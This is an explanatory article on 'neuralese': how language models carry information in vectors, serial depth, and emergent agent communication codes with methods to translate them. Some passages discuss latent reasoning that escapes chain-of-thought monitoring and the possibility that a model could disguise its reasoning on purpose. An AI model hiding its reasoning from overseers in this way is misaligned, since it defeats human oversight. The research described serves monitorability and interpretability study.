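# Neuralese: what the word means, from agents' message vectors to language models that reason without text

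## What "neuralese" refers to, and how language models carry information

Neuralese is content that a neural network holds or passes on as numbers, which people cannot read as they would a sentence. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used the word for the numerical messages that software agents had learned to send each other in cooperative games. Most people who use the word now mean reasoning that a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) does in its internal numbers without writing it down as text. In popular use, it can mean any private code between machines.

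A neural network turns its input into numbers and puts them through a long series of arithmetic operations. Engineers adjust the settings of these operations by training the network on examples or rewards. At any point in the computation, the network's state is a vector, here meaning a list of numbers of fixed length, also called an "activation" or "hidden state". A language model's design determines how much of its work can stay in vectors and how much must pass through words.

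### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. It first converts each token into a vector called an embedding (Quanta Magazine, *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, 2025). The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's, and feed-forward layers process each vector separately.

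Each token has a running vector that connects all these layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also believe that the stream above one token often holds information about other tokens, so the vector above the word "bank" may hold information about other words in the text as well as a refined definition of "bank".

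Layers use the stream only through weighted sums of its numbers. Rotating the whole space of vectors and adjusting the layers' weights to match would therefore leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single number in a vector need not mean anything by itself, so a person can't rely on reading the vector one number at a time.

After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. That token's embedding then enters the first layer, and the process repeats.

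### What a written word leaves out

Suppose a model has read "The cat slept on the" and its final vector gives three possible next words these probabilities: "mat" 0.5, "sofa" 0.3, and "roof" 0.2. The model randomly draws "sofa". In the next round, the bottom layer receives the embedding of "sofa", which is the same list of numbers however likely "sofa" was. The word conveys which of the three was drawn, which is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), but not that "mat" was the most likely or that "roof" was also possible.

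Passing the vector itself keeps all of this, because the probabilities follow from the vector. It also keeps whatever else the vector held.

The gap is much wider with a realistic vocabulary. The forum post *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* calculates that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), about the size of one number in the format that many models use. A vector of 4,096 such numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold at most 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. A model may use far less of that capacity.

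Some evidence suggests that a model's vectors hold useful information beyond the prediction of the next word. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed a vector from one token's computation into the input for the next token, testing the vector from each layer in turn. If only the next-word prediction mattered, the top layer's vector should have worked best. Instead, the best vector came from the seventh of eight layers in one model and the eighth of ten in another. The advantage over the top layer was small, about 0.004 on the usual measure of prediction error, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the result is suggestive at most.

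### What an ordinary transformer already passes on

A standard model retains more than the words it has written, although the three-word example may suggest otherwise. Its attention layers fetch information from earlier tokens' vectors, which the software stores so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. For each token, every attention layer keeps a "key" vector, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a "value" vector, which holds the content that attention copies. These stored vectors are called the KV cache. In the example, the cache may well still hold traces of "mat" after the model has written "sofa", and the model may use them.

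Only the layers above a given layer can read what that layer produced for an earlier token, and the top layer's output never enters the cache. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls the stored computation "depth-frozen". For example, if a 50-layer model reaches an intermediate result at layer 40 while processing its tenth token, layers 41 to 50 can build on that result at the eleventh token, but layers 1 to 40 cannot. If the next stage of the problem needs more than ten further layers, the model must either work the result out again or write it down, because a written token enters at the bottom and passes through all 50 layers.

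Engineers accept the restriction because it lets the model train on every position of a text at once. No layer needs a deeper layer's result for an earlier token. The model has to generate text one token at a time anyway, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, the restriction has no benefit during generation.

The chain of thought, the working a model writes out before its answer, can therefore carry information from later layers back to earlier ones, which the cache cannot do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the model's working memory and the only route for passing information back in this way. Designs that people call neuralese add another route. Coconut, an experimental model from 2024, feeds its last vector back in place of the next word. The design by Wang and colleagues feeds back both the word and the vector.

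### Serial depth

How much a model can work out before it has to write something down depends on how many steps it can do in sequence, each using the result of earlier ones. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but only three rounds if pairs are added in parallel, so the serial depth is three. A transformer does an enormous number of operations in parallel and comparatively few in sequence.

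Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a measure. They break a network down into elementary operations with at most two inputs, and count the longest path from input to output. Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output:

- In the first layer each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, for a depth of 2.
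- Each unit of the second layer multiplies four inputs (1), adds them up in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds but applies no function, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Opaque serial depth is the same count, restricted to the longest stretch of computation between two points that people can interpret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each token in an ordinary language model as such a point, so the depth grows in proportion to L × (log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens in the text, and D is the length of the vectors.

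Most of the steps in this formula come from the model's layers. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, the upper bound is 4,490 steps at the longest text the model accepts, and the length of the text accounts for only 120 of them. For the 27B version, the largest in the family, the upper bound is 11,662. These figures are upper bounds because finding the shallowest possible equivalent of a network is probably intractable. Even so, a longer prompt hardly deepens the computation a model can do without writing, so the model has to write text to carry out a long chain of dependent steps.

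Wang and colleagues argue that feeding vectors back to the input increases serial depth during generation by no more than a constant factor. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, list the same design among those that could greatly increase depth. The claims are compatible because they use different measures of depth. Wang and colleagues count every sequential step, and a model that generates T tokens through L layers takes on the order of T × L of them with or without the feedback. Sheffield and colleagues count only the steps between interpretable points. In a standard transformer, the long chain of steps passes through a written token in each round of generation. Feedback adds a parallel path that carries vectors from one round to the next without passing through a token.

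Sheffield and colleagues decide what counts as an interpretable point by where the output came from. The model must have learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. No one may have added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented symbols, or modified the model to treat its tokens as another type of data. Developers can check these conditions before training starts. The test deliberately ignores how the text turns out, so a chain of thought that later training has made unintelligible still passes.

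A model with low serial depth can therefore still write reasoning that nobody can follow. Legibility and monitorability are separate properties from depth. Legibility is how well a person can follow a text or code by reading it. Monitorability is how well a separate checker can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought, its actions, or both. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle give words its own meanings, but they expect current models mostly to use words as people do, because those models learned language from human text.

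### Four uses of the word

The use of "neuralese" with the clearest origin comes from Andreas and colleagues, who used the word for the message vectors that one trained agent sends to another. Training rewarded the agents for succeeding at a shared task, and no one gave them a code for their messages.

People who work on AI safety now use "neuralese" to mean a single language model feeding its vectors back to itself. The forecast scenario AI 2027 uses the word in this sense, as does *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, which defines it as passing the residual stream back to the model's early layers. The technique has a substantial technical literature, mostly under other names. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys it as "latent chain-of-thought reasoning", a wider category that also includes models that run the same layers repeatedly and models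 that write out meaningless pause markers to allow more computation. "Latent reasoning" is the better term for the whole family, meaning any intermediate steps that a model carries in vectors and does not write out.

Some people use "neuralese" for every internal representation of a neural network, but this makes the word too broad to distinguish a model that must write its reasoning down from one that need not. Under that definition, every transformer has always used neuralese. The broad usage has slight support in Elhage and colleagues' description of the residual stream as a communication channel between layers, but technical writers already call internal representations "activations" or "hidden states".

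Popular accounts describe neuralese as a secret language that machines invent among themselves and people cannot follow. The technical literature does contain codes that nobody designed and that are hard to interpret, but this does not mean that anything is being kept secret. Andreas and colleagues started from the difficulty of interpreting such a code, and their agents' messages were obscure because nothing in training made them resemble English. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether a language model might disguise its reasoning on purpose. That is a serious research question, but it applies to ordinary written text as well.

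The literature uses "neuralese" for message vectors, and it also describes vectors that a model feeds back to itself, though it less often calls them neuralese. Press definitions can be less precise. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains neuralese as reasoning that AIs do "in their heads", in a form humans cannot reliably understand or monitor. That is adequate for a news reader, but it depends on whether people can read the reasoning and doesn't specify what the reasoning consists of. It might therefore include garbled text and exclude a vector that someone had learned to decode reliably.

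### Four questions for each case

Asking the same questions about every experiment, product or news story called neuralese helps to tell them apart. The first question is what carries the content. It could be a vector, a symbol from a fixed set, a sound or plain text, and only a vector avoids the bottleneck in the three-word example. The second is what sends and receives the content. Two separately running agents raise different problems from one model whose output at one step is its own input at the next.

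It also matters where the code came from, because a code that arose in training, unlike a protocol that an engineer wrote, comes with no documentation. Whether the code can be read may depend on whether the reader is a person looking at the raw output, a researcher with access to the model's internals, or another model trained on the same kind of vectors.

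## Agents that send each other vectors: the 2017 paper "Translating Neuralese"

In 2016 two groups of researchers trained neural-network agents to cooperate by sending each other numbers, without giving them a code to use. Both systems worked, but the researchers could work out what the messages meant only by studying them by hand. Andreas and colleagues wanted to translate the messages into English automatically.

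### How a message comes to mean something

The obvious way to teach agents to communicate is to treat sending a message as one more action and let each agent learn by trial and error which messages lead to reward. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) tests this approach and explains that it is hard because a useful message brings no reward unless the receiver already responds to it correctly, and the receiver can't learn to respond until the sender uses the message consistently.

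Instead, they connected the sender's output directly to the receiver's input during training. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates whether raising or lowering each of the network's numerical settings would have reduced the error. With the two agents connected, this calculation runs from the receiver's error back through the message and into the sender's settings. A channel that allows this is called "differentiable". *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) says that continuous messages turn the group of agents into a single large network.

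A toy problem from Foerster and colleagues' appendix shows how meaning can arise this way. The sender sees a digit, 0 or 1. The receiver sees a digit of its own and chooses action 0 or 1. Both get +1 if the two digits and the action add up to an even number, and −1 if the sum is odd, so the receiver can do no better than chance without knowing the sender's digit. Training might go like this:

1. At first the sender's random settings turn its two digits into two arbitrary numbers, say 0.2 for a 0 and 0.1 for a 1. The receiver's prediction of its reward depends slightly on the number it gets, also by chance.
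2. In one round the sender sees 0, and the receiver sees 0 and chooses 0. The reward is +1, but the receiver had predicted about 0. Suppose a larger message would have raised the prediction. Backpropagation then adjusts the sender to send a larger number when it sees 0.
3. In another round the sender sees 1 and everything else is the same. The reward is −1, so the prediction should have been lower, and the sender's number for 1 goes down.
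4. As the two numbers move apart, training also makes the receiver's predictions depend more heavily on the message, which makes the next corrections to the sender larger.

Other combinations of digit and action can push the numbers the opposite way, but the pushes differ in size and don't cancel out. Eventually a large number stands for 0 and a small one for 1. If the receiver's initial settings had been biased the other way, the code would have been reversed. Under trial and error, by contrast, the average reward for either message is zero until a code exists, so the sender has nothing to learn from.

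In a harder test, each agent saw a picture of a handwritten digit from 0 to 9 and had to tell its partner which digit it was, using four one-bit messages. The trial-and-error agents failed to learn the task, while the connected agents learned a binary code for the digits. Their messages were continuous numbers during training, but Foerster and colleagues rounded every message to 0 or 1 when they used the agents after training.

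Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, kept the vectors throughout. Each agent received the average of the vectors the others sent. In one task, simulated cars had to pass through a junction without colliding, although each could see only the squares next to it. With the simplest type of network, at least one collision occurred in 20.6% of runs without communication and in 2.2% of runs with it.

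To find out what the cars were sending, Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted the vectors. Many were close to zero, as if the car had nothing to send, and others fell into distinct clusters. The researchers then ran the simulation with only two cars and examined three of the clusters. Cars sent the vectors in each cluster from one particular place, or in one case from two places, and the other car tended to brake where a collision was possible. This reading of a few signals at one junction was convincing, but a person had to choose the clusters and guess what they meant.

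### Translation by matching beliefs

Andreas and colleagues trained similar agents, which sent a vector of 64 numbers at every step. Their leading example was again a driving game, in which two cars that cannot see each other must cross the same intersection. The cars could avoid a crash by reporting their exact coordinates at every step, or by announcing only when they enter and leave the intersection. If they used English, anyone could tell which strategy they had learned, but it isn't obvious from a list of 64 numbers.

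Andreas and colleagues proposed that a vector and an English phrase mean the same thing if they leave a listener with the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Applying this definition requires only knowing how likely the agent is to send the vector in each situation and how likely people are to use the phrase in each, so the vector doesn't need words or grammar.

To write this down, let *z* be a message, *s* the speaker's situation, and *c* the context, meaning what the listener can observe for itself. The listener's belief after receiving *z* is

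β(z, c) = p(s | z, c) = p(z | s) × p(s, c) ÷ Σ p(z | s′) p(s′, c)

Here p(z | s) is the probability that a speaker in situation *s* sends *z*, and p(s, c) is the probability that *s* and *c* occur together. The sum runs over every situation *s′* the speaker might be in, so the beliefs add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The agents don't need to do any such calculation themselves.

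A second formula scores how badly a phrase *w* would translate *z*:

q(z, w) = Σ p(s, c | z, w) × KL(β(z, c) ‖ β(w, c))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum, over all situations, of the probability under the first belief times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability under the second. It is zero when the beliefs are identical. The sum in *q* averages this divergence over contexts, giving more weight to those in which both the message and the phrase are likely to occur. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest *q*.

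Suppose there is only one context, and the speaking car is in the intersection half the time. The agent sends a certain vector 80% of the time when it is in the intersection and 20% of the time when it is elsewhere. A listener who receives the vector should therefore believe with probability 0.8 that the car is in the intersection. Human drivers in the same game have two phrases that might match:

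- They say "crossing now" 30% of the time in the intersection and 10% of the time elsewhere. The phrase leaves a listener with a belief of 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.
- They say "ok" 60% of the time wherever they are. The phrase is no evidence of anything, so the belief stays at 0.5.

For "crossing now", the score is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.75) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.007. For "ok", it is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.193. The method chooses "crossing now" because its score is lower.

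Real games have too many situations to add up, so Andreas and colleagues estimated the score from random samples. To get the probabilities of messages and phrases, they fitted one model to the agents' behavior and another to records of people playing. They also added random noise to the agents' channel, which smoothed the probabilities of the vectors. The program then scored every phrase on a fixed list. In an example on a slide from their talk, "after you" scores 9.7, "crossing the intersection" 2.3, "going north" 0.5 and "I'm done" 0.2, so the translation is "I'm done", which has the lowest score.

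### Why counting co-occurrences fails

Ordinary machine translation looks for the phrase that most often appears where the original does. In the example above, this method picks the wrong phrase. In the situations where the agent sends its vector, people say "ok" 60% of the time and "crossing now" only 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% of the time. The method picks "ok" because people say it more often, although it gives the listener no information.

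A deeper problem is that people and agents may communicate different things in the same situation. The talk illustrates this with a mathematical formula to which one speaker responds "not sure" and another "yes". Both are responses to the same formula, but neither is a translation of the other. Ordinary machine translation systems can usually ignore this problem because they learn from parallel texts, in which a human translator has already written the same content in both languages. No such texts exist for an agent's message vectors, because no one is fluent in both the vectors and English.

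Andreas and colleagues also considered defining a message's meaning by what it makes the listener do, but rejected this using an example with three shapes. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The target is a large hexagon, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. "Many" gives the listener a more accurate belief about the shape, but only "few" is sure to make the listener pull the correct lever. A translator designed only to produce the correct action would say "few" and mislead the listener about the hexagon. Andreas and colleagues wanted people to understand what agents were communicating, so they chose accurate beliefs as the criterion for translation.

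### What the guarantee covers

Choosing accurate beliefs over good results could in principle lead to bad decisions, but Andreas and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the listener can lose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a translation scores no worse than *D*, the listener's average reward is at most √(2*D*) lower than that of a listener who knows the original language.

The proof uses a standard inequality to show that if the divergence is *D*, the two beliefs can differ by at most √(*D* ÷ 2) in the probability they give to any event. Swapping one belief for the other can therefore change the expected reward of any action by at most that amount. The proof involves this swap twice, once to compare the two listeners' choices under the translated belief and once to return to the original belief, which gives a total bound of 2 × √(*D* ÷ 2) = √(2*D*).

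The limit is √0.014, or about 0.12, for "crossing now" and about 0.62 for "ok". These are worst cases. If the listener only has to guess whether the car is in the intersection, "crossing now" causes no loss, because a listener who thinks the probability is 0.75 makes the same guess as one who thinks it is 0.8. Once *D* reaches 0.5, the limit is 1 and guarantees nothing.

The result applies to a simplified game with one message and one action. It assumes that the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and that the reward depends only on that action and what the two players observed. The driving game, with many steps and messages in both directions, doesn't fit these assumptions.

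A second result applies when people use different strategies to communicate. For example, some drivers might give their position on the map, while others give it relative to the other car. If the strategies share no phrases and one of them matches the agent's code exactly, the method will translate into that strategy's phrases, even if few people use it. Counting co-occurrences would instead favor the most common strategy.

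### The tests

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In two of them, the speaker and listener both saw a pair of colors or a pair of bird photographs, and the speaker had to indicate which was the target. The human phrases came from existing collections of color names and bird descriptions. The possible translations were single words that appeared at least five times in the data for colors, and the 50 most common two-word phrases for birds.

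For the driving game, the researchers paid pairs of online workers to play 382 games on five small maps and send each other messages of one to three words. They kept 100 games for testing. The possible translations were the messages that players had sent more than three times.

The main test measured whether a listener could use a translated message to work out which of two situations the speaker was in. A simple statistical model stood in for the human listener. It agreed with real people's judgments 83% of the time on colors and 77% on birds and on driving. In the results that Andreas and colleagues report, chance is 0.50:

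| Speaker and listener | Colors | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, untranslated | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Person to simulated person, untranslated | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to simulated person, by co-occurrence | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to simulated person, by belief | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Person to agent, by co-occurrence | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Person to agent, by belief | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

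Translating by matching beliefs worked better than translating by co-occurrence in every case. On colors and birds, the simulated person understood the agents' translated messages about as well as messages from people. The best translations of one color message were "magenta", "hot" and "rose", and those of another were "olive", "puke" and "pea". Translations of bird messages included "large bird" and "small brown", which suggests that the agents distinguished birds by rough size and color.

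On colors, the translated messages scored slightly higher than human ones, 0.86 against 0.83. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a better strategy than people use, and that translation preserved it. The evidence for this is weak, because the listener was simulated and the gap was only 0.03.

The driving results were much poorer. An agent's translated message raised the simulated person's score only 7 points above chance, against 27 points for a message from a real driver. A second driving test replayed a recorded person's moves and messages, translated the messages into vectors, and measured how well an agent could play alongside. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with co-occurrence and 1.35 with random translations, compared with 1.93 for two agents sharing a code. Completion rates were almost the same for all three translations, at 64% to 67%.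 The recorded player could not react to the agent, so the test did not measure how well translation works in a real conversation.

### Negation as a change to the vector

The method treats each message as a whole, like an entry in a phrasebook. Human languages are compositional, which means that the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its parts. Someone who knows "green" and "not" can understand "not green" without having heard it before. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) looked for the same kind of regularity in message vectors.

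In their game, the speaker saw up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and had to tell the listener which ones were targets. The researchers had 4,170 human descriptions for 273 versions of the game, each with its logical meaning written out. They also trained a network, without any language, to play the same game by sending a vector of 64 numbers.

They compared a vector with a description by applying both to other collections of objects. A description such as "all green objects" picks out certain objects in each collection, and so does the trained listener when given the vector. If the two selections match in every collection, the vector and the description are probably equivalent. The network's messages agreed with the most common human description on 92% of individual objects, and in 35% of cases they agreed on every object in every collection tested.

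Andreas and Klein then paired vectors that matched a description with vectors that matched its negation, and looked for a single linear operation that turned the first vector in each pair into the second. A linear operation replaces each number in a vector with a weighted sum of all its numbers, using the same weights for every vector. With vectors of two numbers, for example, the operation might reverse both signs. If (2, 1) meant "green", (−2, −1) would then mean "not green".

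The negation operation worked well on new messages. The listener's response to a transformed vector matched the negated description on 97% of objects, and matched it on every object in 45% of cases. In the space of vectors, negation looked roughly like reflection through a central point.

Results for "or" and "and" were weaker. The estimated operation for "or" agreed with the correct logical meaning on 92% of objects, and on every object in 19% of cases. For "and", the figures were 90% and 37%, but a crude rule that accepts only exact copies of the original targets already gets 81% of objects right. The tests used only vectors with a known human equivalent, and Andreas and Klein left open what happens when several operations combine, as in "not green and not round". They had good evidence that the network's code contained something like "not", but not that it had a full grammar.

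### Limits and later use

These experiments show that people can sometimes recover the content of message vectors, but only as far as the listed phrases can express it. The method always returns the closest phrase, even if none is close, although a high score *q* suggests a poor match. An agent could also send distinctions too fine for any color word, and the translation would leave them out.

The method also needs human speech from the same situations the agents were in, since it uses those situations to match messages with phrases. Andreas and colleagues say they had no parallel data, because no one had paired vectors with phrases. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless classes the method among those that depend on parallel data, as the messages and phrases came from the same games. The disagreement is mostly about what counts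 as parallel data.

Levy and colleagues removed that requirement by adapting a technique for translating between human languages without paired texts. They worked with messages made of discrete symbols and used a separate set of English image captions. The translations usually conveyed the main object or theme of a picture but missed finer details.

Andreas and colleagues thought belief matching could extend to any system in which one network encodes information and another decodes it, but researchers do not appear to have applied it to large language models. In a small game, a researcher can sample the possible situations and hire people to play through them. A language model's vectors depend on everything in a long text and on whatever the model has computed from it, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect human remarks for each of those states.

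Some recent agents built from language models also send each other vectors. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one agent passes its hidden states to another, and the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) covers a range of similar designs. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) judges a message by its effect on a receiver, as belief matching does. The researchers removed, shuffled or replaced messages while keeping the receiver fixed, and its output changed as they had predicted. This is good evidence that the vectors carry specific information from one agent to another, but the test does not translate that information into English.

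## Codes that agents build from discrete symbols: signalling-game experiments

The agents in the driving and color games could send any list of numbers, whereas human speakers choose from a stock of words. From about 2016, several research groups gave agents a similar restriction: a fixed list of symbols with no meanings attached. They wanted to know whether the agents would develop a language, and how closely it would resemble a human one. The agents usually learned their task, but their codes rarely had the features of human language unless researchers changed the game to encourage those features.

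A symbol from a list of 100 carries at most 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), so in this respect the codes are closer to written words than to message vectors. A person can copy down every message but still has to work out what it means.

### Lewis's game and its neural version

The experiments derive from a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender knows the situation and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both win if the action suits the situation.

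Suppose the sender knows whether it is raining and can raise a red or a blue flag, and the receiver must decide whether to take an umbrella. Red for rain and blue for dry works perfectly, and so does the reverse. But the players can also get stuck if the sender always raises the red flag. The receiver learns nothing from the flag and may as well ignore it, and if the receiver does, the sender gains nothing by changing.

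In the neural version, usually called a referential game, the sender has to indicate an object. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used pairs of photographs. The sender knows which photograph is the target and sends one symbol. The receiver gets the symbol, sees the photographs in random order, and picks one. Both agents get 1 point if the choice is right and nothing otherwise. In a related version, the receiver sees no candidates and must reconstruct the object's properties from the message.

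### Learning when the channel blocks the error

Foerster and colleagues' method of connecting the sender to the receiver and running backpropagation through both doesn't work directly with symbols. Suppose the sender's network gives symbol *a* a score of 2 and symbol *b* a score of 1, and sends the symbol with the higher score. Raising the score of *b* to 1.1 changes neither the message nor the receiver's response, so backpropagation gives the sender no correction. Drawing the symbol at random according to the scores doesn't help, because the message still jumps from one symbol to another.

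Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, name two common remedies. One is reward-based learning, usually with the REINFORCE algorithm. The sender draws a symbol, and training makes that symbol more likely in the same situation if the result was better than average, and less likely if it was worse. Suppose the sender chooses between symbols *a* and *b*, and draws *a*, which had probability 0.6. The average reward so far is 0.5, and this time the reward is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the score of *a* rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.02, and the score of *b* falls by the same amount. This method requires no information about the receiver's internals, but it is noisy, since a good symbol may earn a low reward because the receiver guessed badly.

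The other remedy, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the random draw with a smooth approximation during training. It adds random noise to the scores and turns them into a blend of symbols, such as 90% *a* and 10% *b*. A small change in a score changes the blend slightly, so the error signal can pass back to the sender. Lowering a setting called the temperature brings the blend closer to a single symbol. After training, the sender sends only whole symbols.

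Chaabouni and colleagues used a hybrid in which the sender learned from reward and the receiver learned by backpropagation. Backpropagation works for the receiver because everything it does after reading the symbol is smooth. In their preliminary tests, the hybrid learned fastest and most reliably. It also removes part of the difficulty that made the trial-and-error agents fail in the digit game, because the receiver gets a precise correction after every round, even when the sender's code is poor.

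### Two codes for four objects

Winning the game does not require a code with any internal structure. Imagine a world of four objects, in two colors and two shapes, and messages of two symbols. Both of these codes give every object its own message:

| Object | Color-shape code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | *ac* | *ac* |
| Red square | *ad* | *bd* |
| Blue circle | *bc* | *bc* |
| Blue square | *bd* | *ad* |

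Agents using either code would win every round. Only the color-shape code is compositional, with *a* for red, *b* for blue, *c* for circle and *d* for square. A receiver that had never encountered a blue square could still work out *bd* from the other three messages. In the scrambled code, *a* is used for both the red circle and the blue square, which share neither color nor shape, so a receiver would have to learn each message separately. The last symbol happens to match the shape, but shape alone doesn't identify the object.

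Researchers usually measure structure by topographic similarity, which is high when similar objects have similar messages. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, calculate it by taking every pair of objects, counting the attributes that differ and the edits needed to turn one message into the other, and correlating the two lists. In this example, each edit replaces one symbol:

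| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edits, color-shape code | Edits, scrambled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the color-shape code, the edits match the attributes exactly, so the correlation is 1. For the scrambled code, every column has an average of 4/3. Multiplying each pair's deviations from the average and adding them up gives −2/3, and dividing by the sum of squared deviations, 4/3, gives a correlation of −0.5. (The standard method correlates ranks, which gives the same answer when there are only two distances.)

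Chaabouni and colleagues added a stricter measure, positional disentanglement, which tests whether each position in a message encodes a single attribute. For each position, it takes the information the symbol gives about its best-matched attribute, subtracts the information it gives about the next best, and divides by the symbol's total information. The score is the average over positions. The color-shape code again scores 1. In the scrambled code, the first symbol gives no information about color alone or shape alone, so it scores 0. The last symbol gives one bit about shape and scores 1, which makes the average 0.5. The two measures rate this code very differently, so a single score can mislead.

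Four objects and four messages allow 24 perfect codes, and 8 of them are compositional in this sense. This proportion falls rapidly as the number of objects and messages grows. With 64 objects (three attributes with four values each) and 64 three-symbol messages, there are about 10⁸⁹ perfect codes, of which 82,944 use one position for each attribute. Networks don't arrive at a code at random, but all perfect codes earn the same reward.

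### Symbols for photographs

Lazaridou and colleagues used photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars, from 20 broad categories. An image-recognition network had already turned each photograph into a vector. After 50,000 training games, agents of every design they tried chose the right photograph at least 99% of the time.

The codes depended heavily on the sender's design. A sender built to compare the two photographs feature by feature used up to 58 of 100 available symbols. A more generic sender used only two, which Lazaridou and colleagues thought roughly separated living from non-living things. That can't have been the whole code, because it would have limited success to about 75%. If about half the objects are living, the two in a pair are both living or both non-living half the time, and the receiver then has to guess.

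To test whether symbols matched human categories, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most often for them, then measured the share of objects that belonged to the most common category in their group. The share was 46% for the 58-symbol code, against 19% expected by chance. They then showed the two agents different photographs of the same kinds of object, such as a Chihuahua for the sender and a Boston terrier for the receiver, so that the agents could not rely on details of one picture. In matching setups, the share rose only from 41% to 45%.

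Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both games and found that the agents' symbols did not stand for kinds of object. They gave the trained agents pairs of random-number vectors instead of photographs. Agents trained on identical photographs still succeeded in 95% of rounds, and those trained on different photographs in 87%, where guessing would give 50%. Random numbers don't depict objects, so the agents must have been communicating about something else.

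The symbols seem to have described a comparison between the two inputs. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target within a pair of random vectors, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. Such a comparison would explain how two symbols could be enough for Lazaridou and colleagues' generic sender, because a symbol meaning something like "the one with more of this feature" can pick out either member of almost any pair.

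Bouchacourt and Baroni also checked which images each agent represented as similar. In the game with identical photographs, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each had a correlation of only 0.33 with those of the original image vectors. The agents represented two pictures of avocados as dissimilar, and a cabin and a telephone as nearly identical. They shared a code that suited their game. The match with human categories that Lazaridou and colleagues measured was probably a side effect, since things of the same kind often share low-level visual features.

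Larger experiments gave more encouraging results. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021), agents trained on large image collections learned to see and communicate at the same time, and could refer to categories not seen in training. The paper still calls their code only "partially interpretable".

Lazaridou and colleagues had already found a more direct way to make symbols readable. Half the time, they trained the sender to label photographs with their English names, using the same symbols as in the game. The share of objects in their group's main category rose to 70%. When the target was one of the named objects, the sender used its exact name 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. In another test, people saw the sender's word and a pair of new pictures, most of which showed nothing the sender had a name for. They chose the right picture 68% of the time. All ten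 people who saw the word "dolphin" used for a stretch of sea chose correctly.

### When a code has parts

Many researchers expected agents to develop compositional codes if they had to describe combinations they had never encountered. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested this with 64 objects, each with one of four colors, four shapes and four styles. An answering agent sees an object. A questioning agent must find out two of its attributes, such as color and shape, and can ask two one-symbol questions. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and were tested on the rest.

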